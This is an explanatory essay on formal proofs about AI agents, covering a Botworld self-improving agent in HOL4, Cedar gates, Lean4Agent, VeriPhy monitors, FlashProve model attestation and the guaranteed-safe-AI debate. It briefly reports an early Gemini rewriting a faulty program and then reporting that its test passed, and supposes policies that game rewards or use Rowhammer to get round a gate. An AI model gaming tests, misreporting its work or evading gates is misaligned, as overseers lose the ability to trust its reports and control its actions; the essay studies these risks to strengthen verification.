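| Botworld in HOL4 | Done |
| Design of the suggester and verifier | Done |
| Library for model polymorphism | In progress |
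| Proof that the suggester and verifier work correctly | Partly done |

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, had already reported that the project was progressing slowly and that HOL needed further development.

### What was hard

The first difficulty was running a program that the agent holds as data. The agent has to run its suggester, whose program may change, but CakeML had no way at the time for a running program to compile and run new code. Kumar and Fallenstein therefore pasted the suggester's text into the agent's program before compiling it. This works for a fixed suggester, but a program that receives new code while running needs an *eval* command, which takes program text and runs it. Specifying and verifying such a command was still a research problem.

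Scale was a bigger obstacle. For example, to prove that a new robot won't destroy its neighbour, the suggester has to work in the inner logic, which initially contains nothing about robots. It has to supply an inner copy of Botworld's rules, the definition of the utility function that scores outcomes, and the machinery for model polymorphism. The log example would need inner copies of *names*, *data*, *exec* and *run*, along with everything they depend on.

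The 2015 software replays each of these definitions and proves that the interpretation still works. The time this takes grows faster than the number of definitions. A trivial property such as "v isn't t + 1" needs very few definitions, so the examples in the 2015 paper would not have exposed the problem.

Kumar and Fallenstein began a second library that turns as many definitions as possible into axioms. This avoids much of the replaying but removes some protection. The first library doesn't allow user-supplied axioms because they can be false, so using the second requires some other reason to believe that each axiom is true in the interpretation.

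Kumar concluded that a self-improving Botworld agent looked possible but would take more effort than expected. He estimated four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on prerequisites. Those prerequisites include CakeML, which was built mainly for other purposes, so the four person-years better reflect the effort this agent would need. That is still at least four times what the reviewer thought the reflection theorem had taken, and far more than a $36,750 grant could pay for.

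### What has changed since 2017

Two of the missing pieces, Candle and CakeML's *eval* command, are now finished. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, including Kumar, added *eval* to the verified compiler in *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023). Old and new code can share values and call each other, so an agent could load a new suggester without stopping. Adding the command meant changing both the compiler and its proofs, which *Cakes That Bake Cakes* describes as an extensive project. That effort should presumably be counted with the original 25 person-years, though Candle needed the command anyway.

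Judging by emberian's 2026 code repository *svenvs*, the growth in proof time is still a problem. The repository describes a system in HOL4 and Candle in which an untrusted AI needs a machine-checked proof to act or to change the system, including its own proof checker.

*Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) distinguishes two kinds of reflection. Computational reflection adds a faster way to prove theorems that the logic can already prove, while logical reflection adds a reflection principle that makes new theorems provable.

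According to emberian, the repository proves that changes of the first kind are safe. One example is adding symmetry, the rule that takes ⊢ a = b and returns ⊢ b = a. It isn't one of HOL Light's ten rules but can be derived from them in a few steps, so adding it to a kernel shortens proofs without making anything new provable. The repository has proofs that an extended set of rules is sound, that Candle's code for the symmetry rule implements it correctly, and that an unlimited series of such improvements stays sound. Another theorem shows that replacing the kernel while the system is running is safe exactly when the new kernel is a sound extension of the old one, in which case the theorems already in memory remain valid.

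Nobody has run such a kernel replacement. Candle prevents users' programs from changing its kernel, so a separate program would have to recompile the kernel, load it and resume the session. In the demonstration that does run, a program adds a proven rule to its own tools without changing the kernel. The repository's automatic checks rebuild only the part that needs only HOL4. Rechecking the theorems about Candle requires a much larger installation.

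For changes of the second kind, where a checker approves a successor with a stronger logic, the repository has an assumption in place of a proof. emberian labels it *loeb_reflection* and says that it should follow from LCA, using Fallenstein and Kumar's library, but that the computation needs too much processor time and memory. Kumar and Fallenstein may well have run into the same problem in 2017. The mathematics for such changes has existed since 2015, but emberian could not get the software to carry it out at this scale.

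### What AI could take off the estimate

Kumar made his estimate when people wrote almost every proof by hand. AI would probably save the most work on the unfinished proof about the suggester and verifier. Kan and colleagues' agents have since proved whole libraries of lemmas about programs, and the unfinished proof could build on the existing specifications of *eval* and Candle.

The closest comparison is a compiler proof, since much of the work behind the agent connects one language's meaning to another's. CertiCoq translates programs written in Rocq's own language into C. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how CertiCoq's developers had Claude Code prove the correctness of one stage of this translation from scratch. They gave high-level guidance and reviewed the result, but wrote none of the Rocq proof. They sometimes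 explained an argument in English, though Claude needed this in surprisingly few cases.

AI can also write definitions in bulk, which the Botworld agent needs in both inner and outer HOL. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes how two models translated a mathematics textbook into Isabelle/HOL in about a month. From 2 to 13 March, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote all the definitions and theorem statements but left many proofs as placeholders. Between 21 March and 3 April, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the last 51 placeholders with proofs. A script restarted the models whenever they stopped, and people intervened only occasionally. However, the models had a textbook to follow, and nobody has written an informal proof for a Botworld agent in that much detail.

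With this help, a few people who know the subject could probably do most of the four person-years of work in months. They would spend much of that time on the design. The external reviewer considered the design decisions less predictable than the implementation. In 2015, the trouble with µ appeared only when Fallenstein and Kumar tried to formalise the theory in HOL4.

Faster proof-writing does less to reduce the computation required. Even if an AI system finds a proof immediately, HOL4 still has to replay the definitions and check every step. An AI system might design a library whose running time grows more slowly, which would help this project more than extra proofs would. Otherwise the agent will have to repeat the computation after the developers have finished, because its suggester must supply the inner copies of the definitions with each proof, unless the verifier can keep them between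 upgrades.

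## Proofs about agents that run on learned models

A Botworld robot would act only on proofs, but today's agents choose most of their actions with a trained neural network. Engineers have proved theorems about such agents, and about older ones that don't learn. The value of a theorem depends mostly on whether it covers the agent's decision rules, its training algorithm, the network or the ordinary code around the network.

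### Agents written as rules

GOAL is a programming language for agents whose state is two lists of formulas, one for what the agent believes and one for what it wants. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* gives a logic for proving properties of GOAL programs. Jensen, in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, formalises such a logic in Isabelle/HOL and uses it on an agent that has to fetch a block.

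The agent starts in a drop zone and has five actions: go to the room with the block, move next to the block, pick it up, return to the drop zone and put it down. Each action has a condition and an effect. For example:

{ B in-dropzone ∧ ¬B holding }   go-room   { B in-room }

B means "the agent believes". If the agent believes that it is in the drop zone, and doesn't believe that it is holding a block, then after *go-room* it believes that it is in the room. Writing G for "the agent has the goal" and ↦ for "eventually leads to", the theorem is:

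B in-dropzone ∧ ¬B at-block ∧ ¬B holding ∧ G collect  ↦  B collect

The proof has one stage for each action. In the first stage, Jensen shows that every action either leaves the agent in its starting situation or takes it to the room, and that *go-room* takes it to the room. He assumes that the agent never neglects an action forever, so it must eventually try *go-room*. The other four stages work the same way.

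Jensen also had to prove that the stated effects don't contradict one another. If they did, no agent could have them all, and the theorem would be vacuous. The general framework takes about 2,400 lines of Isabelle, and the block example takes another 1,100, even though its task has only five steps.

The theorem shows that the agent *believes* it has collected the block. Jensen's model assumes that every action has a fixed outcome and that only the agent's own actions change its beliefs. If the block slips out of the gripper on the way back, the agent will still believe it has delivered the block, and the theorem will still be true. The framework also handles only one agent at a time. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) instead applies model checking to an extension of GOAL, using software that automatically explores the states a system can reach.

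This kind of proof requires the agent's decision rules to be readable. A language model has no list of rules for when it will choose each action, so it has no equivalent of the five conditions in Jensen's proof.

### Learning algorithms

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. The standard mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state and the reward for getting there. Chevallier (2024), in *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning*, formalised these processes in Isabelle and proved that an optimal policy exists:

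∃π. ∀π′ s. value π′ s ≤ value π s

Here *value π s* is the expected total reward from following policy π starting in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The theorem means that a single policy is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. Without it, the best policy from one state might have been a poor choice from another.

Chevallier also formalised Q-learning, an algorithm for agents that don't know the probabilities in advance. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate towards what it has just experienced:

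new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · best Q(s′) − Q(s, a))

In this formula, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, *best Q(s′)* is the highest estimate for any action in that state, γ is the discount on future rewards and α is the step size. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted best estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the old estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 2 to 2.35.

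In the textbook version, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof relies on Aryeh Dvoretzky's theorem about random processes, which Chevallier also formalised.

The convergence theorem is reassuring about the algorithm, but it guarantees little about any one trained agent, because it assumes that training goes on forever and real training stops. Suppose a certain move drops a robot into lava once in 10,000 tries, and the robot made that move 1,000 times in training. There is about a 90% chance that it never fell in, in which case its estimate of that move doesn't reflect the danger.

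The textbook theorem also assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Large systems use a neural network instead, and Q-learning can then fail to converge. The theorem takes the rewards as given, so an agent rewarded for freeing disk space may converge to a policy of deleting everything it can.

Chevallier and Matthew Whyte also used Isabelle to verify part of the training process. They formalised a logic for stating constraints on a path, such as "never enter this region", and a loss function that measures how badly a path violates a constraint. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss. They proved that the loss function matches the logic, apart from some smoothing that training requires, then generated code from the Isabelle definitions and used it to train a network. The proof does not establish whether the trained network obeys the constraint on a new path,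 which they investigated by experiment.

### Neural networks

Researchers can also prove theorems about one particular trained network. The most common kind concerns local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. For an input x made of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, the theorem is:

∀x′. (∀i. |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε) ⇒ label x′ = label x

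The label stays the same for all of the infinitely many altered versions of the photograph in which no pixel changes by more than ε.

A tiny network is enough to show how such a proof works. It has two inputs and calculates two scores:

```
h1  = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2  = max(0, x2 − x1)
cat = 2 · h1
dog = h2 + 0.5
```

For the input (0.8, 0.2), the cat score is 1.2 and the dog score is 0.5, so the label is "cat". Let ε be 0.1. Then x1 is between 0.7 and 0.9, and x2 is between 0.1 and 0.3. So x1 − x2 is at least 0.4, which means h1 is at least 0.4 and h2 is 0. The cat score is therefore at least 0.8 and the dog score is 0.5, which proves that the label can't change. If ε is 0.2, the theorem is false, because the input (0.6, 0.4) gives "cat" a score of only 0.4.

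The calculation was easy because the sign of x1 − x2 never changed. When a sign can change, the verifier may have to check each case separately, and 40 such units could produce 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. Good tools avoid most of these by calculating bounds that cover many combinations at once, but the bounds tend to get looser with each layer.

In 2017, researchers verified properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 hidden units. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verification tools, has since included the image classifier VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The test problems for VGG-16 range from altering a single pixel to slightly altering every pixel. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that Meta released in 2025, has about 400 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as VGG-16. Most of the competing tools are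 large programs without a small kernel to check their reasoning, so accepting their results takes more trust than accepting a HOL theorem.

Another problem, besides size, is that a robustness theorem doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness shows that it will make the same mistake on every similar picture.

For a language model, people would rather have a theorem like this:

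∀prompt. honest prompt (model prompt)

Nobody knows how to define *honest* formally. Local robustness is easy to define because the permitted changes and the required result can both be stated in terms of numbers the network already uses. An honest answer is one that agrees with what the model represents as true, so a definition would have to extract that from the network's internal numbers and compare it with the meaning of an English sentence. Nobody has a formula for either step.

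A model can easily satisfy simpler substitutes without giving correct answers. If the specification requires the same answer however someone words the question, a model that always gives the same false answer will meet it. If it forbids any answer that contradicts a given encyclopedia, a model can meet it by replying "I don't know" to everything.

### Gates around language models

The log theorem avoids these difficulties because it covers every policy, but for the same reason it can't show that a policy is good. It would still hold if an agent overwrote all the other files on the disk with nonsense.

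AWS runs a gate of this general kind, an authorization engine that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) reports that AWS rewrote and verified this engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and that the engine runs a billion times per second.

AWS also develops Cedar, an open-source language for writing access rules, and in late 2025 it began offering Cedar as a check on the tools that AI agents use. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar's developers have described the language in Lean and proved theorems about it, including this one, slightly simplified:

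(∃rule ∈ rules. forbids rule ∧ applies rule request) ⇒ decision rules request = deny

If any rule forbids a request, the decision is to deny it, even if other rules permit it. A rule that a colleague adds later therefore can't override an owner's ban on writes to the log. But the theorem holds for any set of rules, so it doesn't show that the rules are well chosen. For example, a rule that forbids writes to "audit.log" may miss "./audit.log", depending on how the request identifies the file. The program that makes the decisions in practice is written in Rust, and its developers test it against the Lean version on many random inputs rather than proving that the two agree.

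### Lean4Agent

An owner also wants the agent to do its job, which a gate can't ensure. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it should follow. A workflow for fixing a bug might tell a language model to reproduce the bug, write a fix, and then verify the fix.

Another language model annotates each step with preconditions, which must be true before the step, and postconditions, which should be true after it. Lean then checks that the earlier steps establish each step's preconditions. One workflow failed because its *verify_fix* step needed details of the fix but ran in a fresh conversation that didn't include them.

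Lean4Agent assumes that whenever a step's preconditions are true, the language model can produce a result that satisfies the postconditions. It uses this assumption, called *LLMExec*, to prove that the steps fit together. This is almost the opposite of the log theorem, which allows the model to do anything.

Real models make mistakes. If a workflow has ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 60% of runs will have no mistakes. Lean4Agent therefore also checks the records of actual runs. It uses Lean where a condition is precise enough, Python programs for some other conditions, and a language model to judge those written only in English. In one failed run, it traced the problem to the *verify_fix* step, which had accepted a fix although some tests were still failing.

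Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they randomly chose three workflows that passed Lean's check and three that failed, and ran them with five different models:

| Benchmark | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard programming problems from SWE-bench | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved |
| 100 questions about AI research papers | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct |

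The check seems useful for choosing between workflows, although three per group is a small sample. The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the defects that Lean detected. The better programming workflows also tended to have better instructions for retrying after a failure, which might explain part of the gap.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of the annotations by hand and found 36 errors, nearly all of them conditions that were too permissive. Correcting these errors didn't change whether any workflow passed.

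Lean4Agent's diagnoses can also be used to rewrite workflows. In one test, a language model revised the workflow after a failed run, and the agent tried the same problem again. This solved another 7.5% of the programming problems, though some of that gain must come from having another attempt. A more informative test used 20 research-paper questions that agents had first answered wrongly. Rewriting with the diagnosis solved about 7 percentage points more of them than rewriting without it.

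### Code that comes with a proof

When an agent's job is to write code, its owner can require a proof with each piece of code and reject anything that fails verification. Such pieces are sometimes called proof-carrying completions, by analogy with the completions that a programming editor suggests. In the system that *AxDafny* (2026) describes, a language model writes a Dafny program together with the annotations that Dafny needs to verify it. A method that adds up the numbers from 0 to n could look like this:

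```
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The *ensures* line is the specification. The two *invariant* lines state facts that must be true before and after every pass through the loop, and they have no effect when the program runs.

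Dafny checks the second invariant by working backwards through the loop. The invariant s = i(i + 1)/2 must hold after the last command, which adds i to s. So before that command, s + i must equal i(i + 1)/2. The command before it increases i by 1, so before both commands, s + i + 1 must equal (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This follows from the invariant at the start of the pass, because i(i + 1)/2 + i + 1 = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. When the loop ends, i equals n, so the invariant implies the result that the specification requires. Dafny turns each check into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver.

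As with the gate, it doesn't matter which model wrote the code, but someone still has to check the *ensures* line.

Dafny's users also have to trust the solver, the compiler and the program that generates the formulas. In *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) reduce what users must trust for a subset of the language that includes loops, arrays and methods that call one another. They verified a program that generates the formulas and a compiler from Dafny to CakeML. Since CakeML's own compiler is verified, what an engineer proves about a Dafny program in this subset also holds for its machine code.

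### Robots and other physical systems

When a neural network chooses the speed of a robot approaching a wall, a gate can check each choice. Whether a speed is safe depends on how the robot moves, so a proof that the gate keeps the robot safe needs a model of physics. The VeriPhy system builds such gates and proves them correct.

An engineer starts with a mathematical model of a robot, including its equations of motion, and proves that the robot never hits a wall. A tool called ModelPlex then turns the model into two monitors, which are formulas to check while the robot is running. One checks the controller's choices, and the other checks that the robot moves as the model predicts. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that these formulas are about exact real numbers, which a computer can't store, so they aren't yet safe to run as a program. VeriPhy converts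 them to machine arithmetic and uses CakeML to produce machine code, with proofs that safety carries over at each stage.

In a simplified version, the robot is 1 metre from the wall and the network chooses a new speed every half second. The controller monitor allows a speed only if the robot can't cover the remaining distance in that time. It allows 1.8 metres per second, because the robot will travel 0.9 metres. It blocks 2.4 metres per second, and the robot stops instead. To deal with rounding, VeriPhy calculates a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. If rounding leaves the distance to the wall between 0.99 and 1.01 metres, the upper bound on the robot's travel must be at most 0.99 metres. This sometimes blocks a safe speed but never allows an unsafe one.

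The other monitor deals with a weakness in most of the theorems described so far, which is that nobody may notice when the environment model is wrong. At 1.8 metres per second, the robot should be at least 0.46 metres from the wall after 0.3 seconds. If a sensor shows only 0.30 metres, perhaps because the floor slopes, the monitor raises an alarm and the robot brakes. The theorem is then roughly:

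(no alarm up to time t) ⇒ (the robot is safe at time t)

After an alarm, the theorem no longer guarantees that braking will work, because the robot is already behaving in a way the model excludes. The sensors also have to be accurate. Even so, an alarm is much better than no warning. The owner of the log could use the same idea by having the gate compare the log with a stored fingerprint before each request. This wouldn't stop a stray backup job from changing the log, but it would reveal the change.

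### Proving which model replied

None of these theorems shows that a language model gives good answers, so owners have to rely on tests. But test results are useful only if the model that answers is the tested one, and a provider could secretly replace it with a cheaper one. FlashProve, the prototype from Anthropic and its academic partners, is designed to detect such a swap.

The provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It then attaches to each reply a proof that anyone can check against the fingerprint without seeing the weights. The central theorem, again called soundness, is roughly that a provider has almost no chance of producing a valid proof for a reply that the fingerprinted model would not give to that prompt. The theorem does not cover whether the reply is true or useful, so FlashProve can produce a valid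 proof that the model gave a reply citing an invented legal case.

According to Help Net Security, FlashProve has three programs: a prover that generates the proofs, a fast verifier in C++ and a slow verifier in Lean. A Lean theorem shows that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast verifier agreed with the slow verifier on every test proof, but no theorem guarantees that it always will. A cautious auditor can therefore use the slow verifier, after checking that the Lean statements match the paper.

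Nobody has formally verified the prover. This shouldn't affect soundness, because a sound verifier rejects bad proofs from any source. But a bug in the prover could reveal the provider's weights. The time it takes to generate a proof might also reveal them, a risk that Anthropic left out of this version, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

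The model in the theorem also differs from the models that companies normally run. FlashProve proves statements about a version of the model that uses only integers, while ordinary services use floating-point numbers, which round differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer version's first choice of token (a word or piece of a word) at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the integer version to use FlashProve's strictest check. Requests are limited to 1,024 tokens, and generating the proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as processing the same text normally.

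*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the integer version by checking random samples of the ordinary computation. If half of the computation behind a reply is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the wrong half is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. A dishonest provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts still has only about a 1 in 2 trillion chance of success. But the default settings don't guarantee catching a provider that skips slightly less than half of the computation, which is within the permitted limit. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 691 samples instead of 105 for each of the three kinds of check, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work.

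Song has machine-checked much of the underlying mathematics in Lean and lists what the guarantee does not cover. Two of the exclusions are especially relevant to agents: the model may cut its own reasoning short, and the tools it consults may return false information.

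## The dispute over proofs of safety for advanced AI

FlashProve can show which model wrote a reply, and a gate can block particular actions, but neither shows that an AI system is safe overall. Some researchers want proofs that do, because they think that once AI systems outsmart people, proof will be the only evidence of safety worth relying on. Critics answer that a proof applies only to a formal description, so it can't by itself rule out harm in the real world.

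### The case for relying on proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any mental task. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People can check a system's proof without understanding or trusting the system, just as a kernel can check a proof from a faulty tactic. Testing is much weaker against a clever adversary, who needs only one case that the testers missed.

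In their plan, AI first discovers useful algorithms and then rewrites them as ordinary code that comes with a proof. Most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Tegmark describes a toy version in a talk called *Provably Safe AI*. A tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. This may not work for everything a network has learned. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares the problem to that of a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but not how they recognise their own mother.

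Special hardware would then refuse to run code that lacks a suitable proof. Suppose terrorists want to design a virus with AI, make it in a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, and any one of these checks could stop the attack.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned such ideas into a general framework. Its co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

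### World model, specification and verifier

In this framework, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts. One is a world model, which describes the system's environment and may have to cover much more than a computer.

| Part | What it does | In the log example | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the AI's outputs | The definitions of *names*, *data* and *exec* | Assumptions left implicit in the training data | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
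| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The log never changes | None | Everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | The HOL4 proof | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read |

The AI can stay a black box, since the verifier may check each output instead of the system that produced it. Besides a proof that nothing will go wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proven upper limit on the probability of failure and, if necessary, an estimate that would converge on the right answer with unlimited computing power.

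Some of their examples are close to existing work, such as translating C programs into Rust. Others are far more ambitious, such as a system that would design interventions in the Earth's climate, and one that would screen orders for synthetic DNA using a world model that relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier for the DNA system would have to show that the risk of harmful use is below a chosen limit.

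### The ARIA programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. Ammann writes in the programme's updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

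In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would develop such guarantees for real industries. One team wanted AI to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. Grid operators had avoided this kind of AI because it lacked safety guarantees.

By late November, ARIA had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA put £18 million into verification tools instead. It later dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that AI progress has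 disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper gives no protection against a model that someone else runs without one. Ammann, who has taken over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

Dalrymple is now an adviser to the programme and has moved further from his original position. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes his turn from formal verification to an approach based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that he finds current models more aligned than he had expected.

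Tegmark still works on verification, but on a narrower target. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) presents a project to verify the code behind Signal, which DeepMind's agents also worked on later that year. People write the specifications, coding agents can write the proofs, and the project's tools list every unproved assumption with a reason for it.

These changes were mostly responses to the speed of AI progress, so they don't refute the original argument. But two years after the framework appeared, its best-known supporters were mainly proving the same kind of theorem the seL4 team had proved in 2009.

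### Nobody has a formula for harm

The dispute is over how far proofs can be relied on, and not every critic wants less verification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that he likes formal verification but that many papers substantially over-claim. Dalrymple and colleagues, who thank him in their paper, likewise want to combine proofs with testing and other methods.

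While working on the Botworld agent in 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein called proofs about AI premature because nobody had clear specifications. For example, a company might want to prove that its chatbot never gives harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends on who asks and what they do next. Telling a nurse the fatal dose of a drug is useful, while telling a poisoner is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but that faces the same obstacle as formally defining honesty.

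A measurable substitute can be worse than nothing if an AI optimises for it. If the specification says that hospital admissions must not rise, a system could meet it by making it harder for sick people to be admitted.

The problem exists even when only software is involved. An engineer can prove that an agent's own code resists attack, but proving that the agent's ordinary-looking web requests never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database would require a model of that database, and of every other program the agent might reach.

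Supporters of the approach reply that engineers can specify a whole system even when they can't specify its parts. For example, "the car never hits a pedestrian" doesn't require a definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. They add that engineers can choose a specification that forbids more than necessary. Kumar and Fallenstein suggest looking for designs that reduce a safety problem to functional correctness, as seL4's design does for security. Supporters also argue that AI can propose specifications and find cases that one specification allows and another forbids.

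Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. This reply seems hasty, because people can train a model on their ratings of its answers without defining a good answer, whereas a proof requires a written definition first. The framework allows a specification to use a neural network trained to recognise harm, but the theorem would then guarantee only that this network never flags harm.

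Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. As part of this argument, the paper proves that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. That result alone is not very worrying, because SAT solvers routinely handle enormous formulas even though the problem they work on is also NP-complete. Engineers can also design a system to be easy to verify.

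### World models at the scale of society

The DNA example shows how much a world model might have to contain. Predicting whether an unfamiliar virus will harm people seems to require a model of the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The modeller would also need data about the body's current state. When scientists at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

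But a useful guarantee may not need a simulation. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse any order that resembles a known pathogen, and an engineer could prove that it follows this rule. The rule would stop many dangerous orders, but it wouldn't stop an order for a pathogen unlike any known one, which is what people most fear from advanced AI.

An imprecise model can also be safe to use, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. Suppose a robot shares a room with a person. The engineer assumes only that people move at no more than 3 metres per second, and doesn't try to predict where the person will go. If the robot takes half a second to stop, the person can cover 1.5 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to start braking while the gap is larger than 1.5 metres plus its own stopping distance. The resulting theorem holds whatever the person does within that speed limit,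 much as the log theorem holds for every policy.

This works for collisions but not for conversation. If the model allows a person to respond to a message in any way, every message has some possible response that ends badly, and the verifier must reject them all. To let useful messages through, the engineer has to rule out some responses, and for that the model must include a theory of human psychology.

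Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general arguments. One is that an AI capable of taking over would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weak because an attacker can try something, watch what happens and adjust, and needs only one plan to work, while a safety proof has to cover every output. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model of the world.

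Their other argument, which is much better, is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least has them written down, so regulators and the public can challenge them. But this is mainly a reason to write the model, and it doesn't give any reason to believe the model is accurate enough for the theorem to matter.

### From the model to the machine

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. The reply is that current physics is accurate under the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them.

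Ordinary hardware is a bigger concern. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row. The usual model of memory assumes that reading changes nothing. A policy that could carry out this attack might alter the gate or the log without requesting a write.

Engineers who verify physical systems usually make weaker claims than those in the framework. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check for design errors in part of the system that guided the Perseverance rover to its landing on Mars in 2021, but the check didn't show that the rover would land safely. One analysis attributes about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

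The owner of a machine also has to know that a safety proof applies to that machine. The buyer of a DNA synthesis machine can't easily confirm that its circuits match the ones in the proof, and taking it apart could create new security problems. Ammann lists this as an open question for ARIA. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, though the guarantee this hardware offers would also depend on a physical model.

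The mismatch can also be in software. When researchers asked an early version of Gemini to test a deliberately faulty sorting program, it rewrote the program correctly and then reported that the test had passed. An agent could similarly rewrite a faulty program and prove the theorem about the corrected version. Proving the theorem about the deployed machine code, as CakeML's users and DeepMind's agents have done, guards against this.

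Dalrymple and colleagues recommend handling unforeseen errors by monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a trusted backup when the world model's predictions fail, much as VeriPhy does. This helps if the error shows up in time and the system can reach a safe state, as a car can by pulling over. There is no such state once the design of a virus is on the internet, because nobody can recall the design.

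### Systems that keep changing

A proof about one version of a program doesn't cover the next, and AI companies update their models constantly. Of the objections to safety proofs, this one has the best answers. If the verifier checks outputs, retraining the model doesn't matter, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the outputs were produced. A system can also be allowed to run only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Tegmark and Omohundro propose governing changes to the rules themselves with a second layer of rules, such as a formally defined voting procedure. Löb's theorem becomes a problem only if the AI has to use the verifier's own logic to approve changes to the verifier.

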